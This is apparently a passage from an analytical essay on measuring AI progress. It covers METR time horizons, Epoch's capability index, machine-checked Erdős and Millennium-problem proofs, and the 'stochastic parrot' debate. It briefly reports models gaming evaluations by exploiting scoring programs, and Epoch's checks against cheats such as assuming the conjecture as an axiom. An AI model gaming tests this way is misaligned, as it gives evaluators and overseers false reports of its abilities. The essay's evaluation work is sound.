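METR investigated that possibility inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was sure that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR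 also acknowledged that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually low.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) But he grants that, judging by released models alone, one could argue the pace hasn't changed, apart from a jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz and Naam disagree about whether progress is steady or speeding up, and neither position supports the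 ceiling claim.

Measuring the speed of progress this way assumes that a point represents the same gain everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI intends this, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A forum post, *General capability*, objects that the intervals depend on the assumptions of the statistical model, as they do with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. Another post, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, questions whether one scale is enough, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, and estimates four separate skills instead.

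Perfect scores cause a more technical problem because the formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch treats them as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would correspond to 44 points. The index draws on many scores, which dampens the effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of 99.9% still matters. If so, it probably matters most for the newest models, since they have the most scores near 100%.

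These are good reasons not to take a figure such as "90% faster" too literally. But they don't support the idea that progress stopped, because changing the units of measurement can't make a flat trend rise.

### Tasks measured in human working time

METR's measure is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when a model can complete it at a stated success rate. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

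An eight-hour horizon therefore means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for eight hours. The model is typically several times faster than a person.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve of the same shape as Epoch's to the model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task, H is the 50% horizon, and β is a number that sets how quickly success falls off, then the chance of success is

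P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(H / t)))

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so β, the fall in log-odds with each doubling of task length, is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings past the 50% horizon, which gives a 43% chance of success.

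| Length of task | Chance of success from the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The figures at the ends of this table are extrapolations, but those in the middle would be unusual for a person. Someone who could do half of all five-hour programming tasks would rarely fail as many as one in five half-hour tasks. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so it improved mainly on long tasks.

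A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in which group could rely on the model much more than the average suggests, but this is often hard to know beforehand.

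Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate 50% horizons from METR:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last horizon is 1,440 times the first. That is ten and a half doublings in 39 months, or one every 3.7 months.

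METR's published doubling times for models' time horizons vary with the period measured. Its 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate, 7-fold at the 131-day rate, and 17-fold at the 89-day rate. The rate since 2024 is the fastest partly because it leaves out most of the slow period after GPT-4.

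METR also considered a straight line, which fitted the early data much worse than an exponential. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because growth in the horizons had not begun to slow and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the data would then put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. The record therefore can't rule out a ceiling somewhere above the latest models, and probably no record could, but it does rule out one near GPT-4, where many people in 2023 and 2024 expected it.

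### Why the newest horizons are uncertain

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its tasks include plenty that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The long-term trend is more certain than the latest value. The doubling time since ChatGPT would be 4.2 months if Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, and 3.0 months if it were 66 hours. But an apparent acceleration over a single winter could easily be noise.

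In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Cheating then made horizons even harder to measure. A model can sometimes pass a test by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR's staff have to find these cases and decide how to count them. In June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how it counted the cheating, a range too wide to show much about the trend.

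METR's latest attempt to fix this is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This agrees with the older figures, since at that rate a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would have grown to about 46 hours by September.

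According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. This is a weakness in the new figures, because an estimate of how long a week's work takes is easier to get wrong than a timing of an hour's work. METR also included tasks that need judgment, and models did badly on them. For example, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

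### Half the time, on tidy tasks

When the Mythos result caused alarm online, Marcus answered in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar. He argued that the main problem with these systems is reliability, which a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address. The Opus 4.5 curve lends his objection some support. If the curve held at the extremes, a user who wanted 99% success would have to keep to tasks of about seven seconds.

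METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, since Opus 4.5 improved at 50% but not at 80%. The 80% horizon caught up soon afterwards. Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview, about nine times the figure for Opus 4.5, though METR had changed its set of tasks in between. Marcus was right about how reliable the models were, but their 80% horizon was growing too.

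A second complaint, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are contrived. He cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: a program must be able to score every task, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely limited, and few mistakes have serious consequences. He also thinks the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. METR accepts much of this. It says models do worse on messier tasks, and that the people it timed were slower than a professional who already knew the project would have been. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

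The error matters less if it inflates every human time by the same factor. If every human time were ten times too long, a 40-hour horizon would really be four hours, but the doubling time would be the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, the models would be about a year behind where the chart places them. If the error grows with the length of the task, the chart also overstates how fast the models are improving.

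Naam argues that the gap is large and growing, citing records that OpenAI and Google have published about AI agents in their own research. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the projections did between June and October 2026.

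OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports these shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at March's success rate more than doubled in seven months. This may be slower than METR's latest rate, but it is far from a plateau. The figures are OpenAI's estimates of its own systems, and researchers may have given agents different kinds of work as the agents improved. The figures also support Naam's main point, since models that supposedly complete half of all week-long tasks were completing less than half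 of three-hour ones in a real company.

Critics also suspect that companies pick flattering benchmarks and train for them. Epoch agrees that developers may publish only their best results, so it runs some tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which include bad results too. It has no such remedy for training aimed at the tests. Epoch says such training can lead it to overestimate some models and seems more common among developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A combined index like the ECI is harder to inflate than one benchmark, such as the compromised SWE-bench Verified, because a developer would have to prepare for dozens of tests. But many of those tests resemble one another, and nearly all have answers that a program can check. The ECI may therefore be a poor guide to progress on anything other than checkable problems, even if it measures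 progress on those accurately.

### What forecasters expected

Professional forecasters and people with good forecasting records have mostly underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores would rise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

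Simple extrapolation did better, if one chose the right growth rate. In a 2025 paper, METR estimated that OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. At the paper's seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have reached nine or ten hours by the time Astra came out in September 2026. At a four-month doubling time, which METR hinted at by saying that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, it would have reached about 33 hours. The reported result, about a working week, is much closer to 33 hours.

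*AI 2027*, the most famous forecast of fast progress, was too fast. Published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the scenario had models completing months-long software tasks by late 2026, according to Naam. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take even one month requires about two doublings, or seven months at the latest rate, and Naam would say that models are much further from doing a month of real work. The group has since revised its forecasts.

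Experts closer to the research have also been surprised in the other direction, by a larger speedup than they expected. Mowshowitz recalls that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup before it looked inside Anthropic and estimated a factor of two.

One forecast of a slowdown could still prove right. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, put growth at about ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their spending on compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of about ten times a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

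## How models perform on long tasks and unsolved problems

Most of the benchmarks behind the capabilities index and the time horizons use tasks that somebody had already solved. A model that does well on them may be partly recalling its training text, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested. An unsolved problem is a better test of the recall claim because nobody has published the answer. The test does require a way to tell a real solution from a merely plausible one, and in mathematics a program can now do much of that checking.

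The first famous claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding the solutions in papers that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős problems, hadn't known about those papers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

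In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly the same distance apart. A square grid gives many such pairs, and Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how the model got more pairs by building a more elaborate grid in a higher dimension and flattening it onto the page. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, has since improved on the model's arrangement.

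Mathematicians also set their own test in February 2026, called First Proof, using ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In a second round, the organizers themselves ran four AI systems on problems whose proofs nobody had posted online. Thirty referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

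### What a proof checker rules out

Expert referees are slow and can miss mistakes. The alternative is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and have a computer check it. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person might write that a = 2k and b = 2m, so a + b = 2(k + m). Lean also needs a definition of "even", a definition of addition, and a rule for factoring out the 2. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms, and previously checked theorems.

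The proof about dots on a page took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. The need for so much detail made formal proofs rare until recently, but models now do much of the translation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages. The company says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process, so human referees miss errors too.

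Barring bugs in Lean itself, a proof that passes has no invalid steps, but it may still prove the wrong thing. One example is the conjecture that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as 11 is the sum of 3, 3 and 5. If the code's definition of a prime wrongly included 1, Lean would accept a proof of a weaker theorem. If the code required the odd number to be both above 5 and below 5, almost any claim about it would be provable, because no such number exists. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is much less work than checking the proof, since the statement may be only a few lines long.

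Lean also can't check whether a readable paper contains the same argument as the code. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but the proof in the paper may not be the one Lean checked.

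### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of successes can't show how often models succeed. Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to pick problems in advance. He chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from 652 open Erdős problems, and Epoch turned them into 68 formal conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) states that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

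Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A program called Comparator then checked that the submission proved exactly Epoch's statement, used no additional axioms and passed Lean's kernel on a clean machine. These checks blocked cheats such as assuming the conjecture as an axiom or redefining one of its terms to make it trivial. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean.

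A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Epoch didn't count it. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had measured spending at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At the correct prices, the third solution cost $405.

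Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
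| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch tried 56 of the unsolved problems two to five times each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. Astra solved more problems when Epoch spent more, but it did not solve most of them at any budget Epoch tried.

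Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and it is fairly easy to explain. Choose n different whole numbers such that no two selections from them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, because each total from 0 to 15 comes up exactly once. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number, N, can be. He conjectured that it can never fall below some fixed fraction, c, of 2ⁿ:

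N ≥ c × 2ⁿ

With 1, 2, 4 and 8, the largest number is 8/16, or 0.5 of 2⁴. With 3, 5, 6 and 7, it is 7/16, or about 0.44. The best earlier construction, for larger n, reached about 0.22. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. For any positive number ε, however small, there are sets with

N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ

Astra's proof doesn't show how large n has to be. Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural, and put a sketch on his website. People supplied the question, the formal statement, the tools and the first explanation that was easy to follow. Astra found the proof and wrote it in Lean without guidance, and Comparator verified it.

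Astra can't have memorized the solutions, because none existed when Epoch assembled the problems in August 2026. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A model reproducing an obscure source would more likely give the same argument each time.

Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about how much novelty this implies, because solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. On the other hand, a score of 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, since it could have found a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

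People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. They form 372 families, each with a main result and related papers. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, but dividing 372 by 4,000 wouldn't give a fair success rate, because OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough.

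Some of the claims would be extraordinary coming from a person. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a manuscript claiming that five colors are not enough to color every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians already knew that the minimum was 5, 6 or 7. Another manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists had rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumors of an AI proof.

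Fewer than half of the results came with machine-checked proofs. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives 42% of the main results. The two may have counted different things, and OpenAI was still adding Lean files. OpenAI warned that some of the results without machine-checked proofs could have problems. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Lean catches this kind of error, but none of the three had a Lean proof, as Mowshowitz points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

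The remaining papers need human readers, who may struggle with them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. Confirmation so far seems to have come more from Lean than from people who understand the proofs.

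The same is true of the most closely examined result since then. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another million-dollar problem. Five physicists recruited by OpenAI accepted the proof on November 10, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the statement in the Lean code matched the problem, while a program verified the reasoning. They published the code, which is about a million lines long, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. It may be some time before anyone can explain why the theorem is true.

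OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long any program must take to solve certain logic problems. A Lean proof is public, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are examining the result. They have stressed that their review doesn't certify it, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

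How much help the model had is harder to verify. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The exceptions include the paper on the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous result in the collection, which people edited for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the claim about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not who suggested the idea.

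The origin of the Navier–Stokes solution is already in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The allegation matters for the recall claim because unpublished work that reaches a model can supply an answer just as a published paper can. It doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

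Outside the AI companies, mathematicians mostly seem to use models as assistants. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

### Writing code and releasing software

Marcus praised an earlier set of Astra's proofs but argued that success in mathematics doesn't show an ability to reason about science in general. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, he said that mathematics has clear right and wrong answers and endless practice problems, while most real decisions have neither. Software lies somewhere in between, because a program can test whether code runs correctly but not whether anyone needs it.

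Porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is an example of a very long task with a good way to check the result. Porting means rebuilding an existing program for a new setting, often in another programming language. According to a developer's account, AI agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days in July 2026 under one supervising engineer. To read all of that in eight-hour days, the engineer would have had to get through about 100 lines a minute, so automated tests presumably did most of the checking.

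The old program determined what the new one should do, so people had already supplied the hardest part of the design. The port is therefore weaker evidence of originality than an Erdős proof, although the agents couldn't have recited a version that didn't exist yet. It is better evidence that agents can keep half a million lines of code consistent. But the people who did the work also reported the result, and faults in a program this large may take months to appear.

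In a broader study of AI's effect on software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). At the top of that range, a developer who used to make 100 changes for every ten releases would now make 280 changes for 13 releases, more than twice as many per release.

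Some of the additional code may be worthless, but people also have to review changes, decide what to include and persuade others to use the result, and writing code faster does little to help with any of that. Counting changes can mislead, as programmers' impressions did in METR's trial, where they felt faster but worked more slowly. The study shows that producing working code is only part of producing software that people want, but it provides little evidence about whether the code was original.

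### Research that people have to judge

In research, a program can often confirm that an experiment ran, but not that it was the right experiment or that the conclusion follows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

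Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The judges had spent months on their own answers, which might have made them hard to please, but it also put them in the best position to notice a shallow answer. The agents completed the engineering but failed at the part that required judgment about what would count as a good answer, so their trouble can't have been a lack of published code to copy.

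A dispute over an enzyme discovery shows how hard it can be to tell what a model contributed, even when laboratory work can establish what the enzymes do. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

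If the Copenhagen group is right, the essential information may have come from the user rather than the training text. Checking when a model's training data ends would not reveal this. Epoch's Erdős test avoids the problem by running models alone, on open problems, with a published set of tools. Company announcements rarely give this much detail.

### What remains of the recall claim

The strict recall claim, which had already failed for school arithmetic, now fails for some research mathematics too. Machine checking makes it very hard to dismiss Astra's Erdős proofs as mistakes that look like proofs.

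The broader version, that models recombine what people have written, fits many of the successes well. One of the results OpenAI announced in August 2026 was on the soficity problem, which asks whether infinite groups can always be approximated by finite ones. Scientific American reported that Astra's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, said the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of the August results within a day, without internet access. If so, the ideas needed were probably available to anyone who had absorbed enough of the literature, and models have an advantage over people in absorbing it.

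But neither of the two earlier papers contained the theorem, and mathematicians who could have read both hadn't put them together. Much of human mathematics would also count as mere recombining if this does.

Whether a problem is old or new doesn't explain the failures either. Agents solved a few problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet couldn't satisfy the researchers behind two conference papers. A more likely explanation is that models do better when they have a reliable way to check their work as they go. Astra could test its drafts in Lean for 16 hours and discard everything that failed, so it needed only one good idea among many bad ones. An agent writing a research paper has to recognize its bad ideas without such a test. Checking isn't sufficient, since Astra failed to resolve 63 of the 68 conjectures even with Lean.

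The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, known as the mass gap, may be a good test of how far recombination can go. OpenAI's proof of the first half builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished proving the first half by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If a model finds one soon, it will be hard to argue that people had already done most of the work.

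## Whether pattern matching rules out understanding

Some critics claim that a language model does not understand, however well it performs. Even if a model proved the Yang–Mills mass gap, an open problem in mathematical physics, that would not refute the claim. Some of these critics add that a system without understanding must eventually fail at something, and a test can show whether it does. Others think that understanding requires something no test could detect. Some have argued both.

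### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bender also co-wrote the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the dispute, traces it back to a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

By form, they mean the parts of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

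M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. For example, "Open the window!" might be paired with the speaker's wish for fresh air. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same in every context, but a listener needs more than that to work out what a speaker means. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) gives the example of someone who wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes. The first person takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and the second objects that they never said to bring it.

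A model trained only on text receives expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which expressions go with which intents, however much text it has.

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which has never seen a rope or a coconut, replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A. She has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus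 can't help.

The story ends with Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they asked GPT-2 about the bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that they also thought no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only on text, could do sums of that size in the same year as their prediction.

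The prediction about sums probably failed because what people write depends on facts about the world. People write "eight" after "three plus five equals" because that is what they get when they count. Bender and Koller make a similar claim about programs, saying that a model trained on Java code without ever seeing it run couldn't learn what the code does. Colleagues pointed out that collections of programs include tests, such as one that requires add(2, 3) to return 5. Bender and Koller accept that such a test links the code to something beyond its form, but reply that developers would have to equip the model to recognize tests. This doesn't seem necessary. A model that can add will predict the 5 better than one that can't, even if nobody has told it what a test is, just as nobody described the board to the Othello network.

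They also reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. That conclusion follows only if memorizing is the only alternative to grasping intents. An octopus that had read every manual on knots, levers and bears might give good advice to A and still be unable to pick out a coconut on a beach. They treat advising and picking out objects as one ability, but their argument is convincing only for picking out objects. A model given text and a separate set of unlabeled photographs would have no way to learn which photographs show dogs.

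However, many current models train on images paired with text, and they use tools, so they can read the results of commands they write. Bender and Koller explicitly limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They accepted that a system might learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Their argument therefore doesn't apply directly to most leading chatbots of 2026. To extend it, someone would have to show that captions, human ratings and the results of commands leave out something essential about intent. These sources may well leave out a lot, but that alone wouldn't make learning meaning impossible.

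One passage shows how the argument could be defended against almost any success. Some translation programs learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to copy. Bender and Koller note that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply is consistent, but anyone can repeat it for each new task that programs learn to do.

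### What the word "just" adds

People often shorten the argument to say that a model just predicts the next word or just matches patterns. That description may be true, but "just" also implies that there is something the model can't do, and people usually don't specify what.

Next-token prediction describes how a model is trained and what it produces, but not the computation in between. Humans can similarly do algebra because of natural selection, which favored whatever helped our ancestors leave surviving offspring, but that doesn't mean doing algebra is just a form of reproduction.

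A very small network gives a more exact example. In 2023 Neel Nanda and other researchers studied one that had trained on sums that start again from 0 after 112. In this system 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and did badly on others. Much later in training, it suddenly became almost perfect on sums it had never trained on. When the researchers looked inside, they found that it was treating numbers as angles on a circle. On a circle divided into 113 equal steps, the number a is at

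θ(a) = 360° × a / 113

The number 100 is at about 318.6° and 20 is at about 63.7°. Together they make 382.3°, which is the same position as 22.3°, and that is the position of 7. The network used several such circles and combined the angles with rules from trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This network did just match pairs of numbers to answers, but the conclusion that it could only repeat stored sums would have been right early in training and wrong later.

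Some descriptions of a mechanism do rule out certain abilities. A table of word pairs can't keep track of Ana's keys over two sentences, because it has no record of anything before the last word. The description "predicts the next token" is much less specific, so it rules out much less. Enthusiasts, in turn, can't show that a model understands anything just by showing that its mechanism allows understanding.

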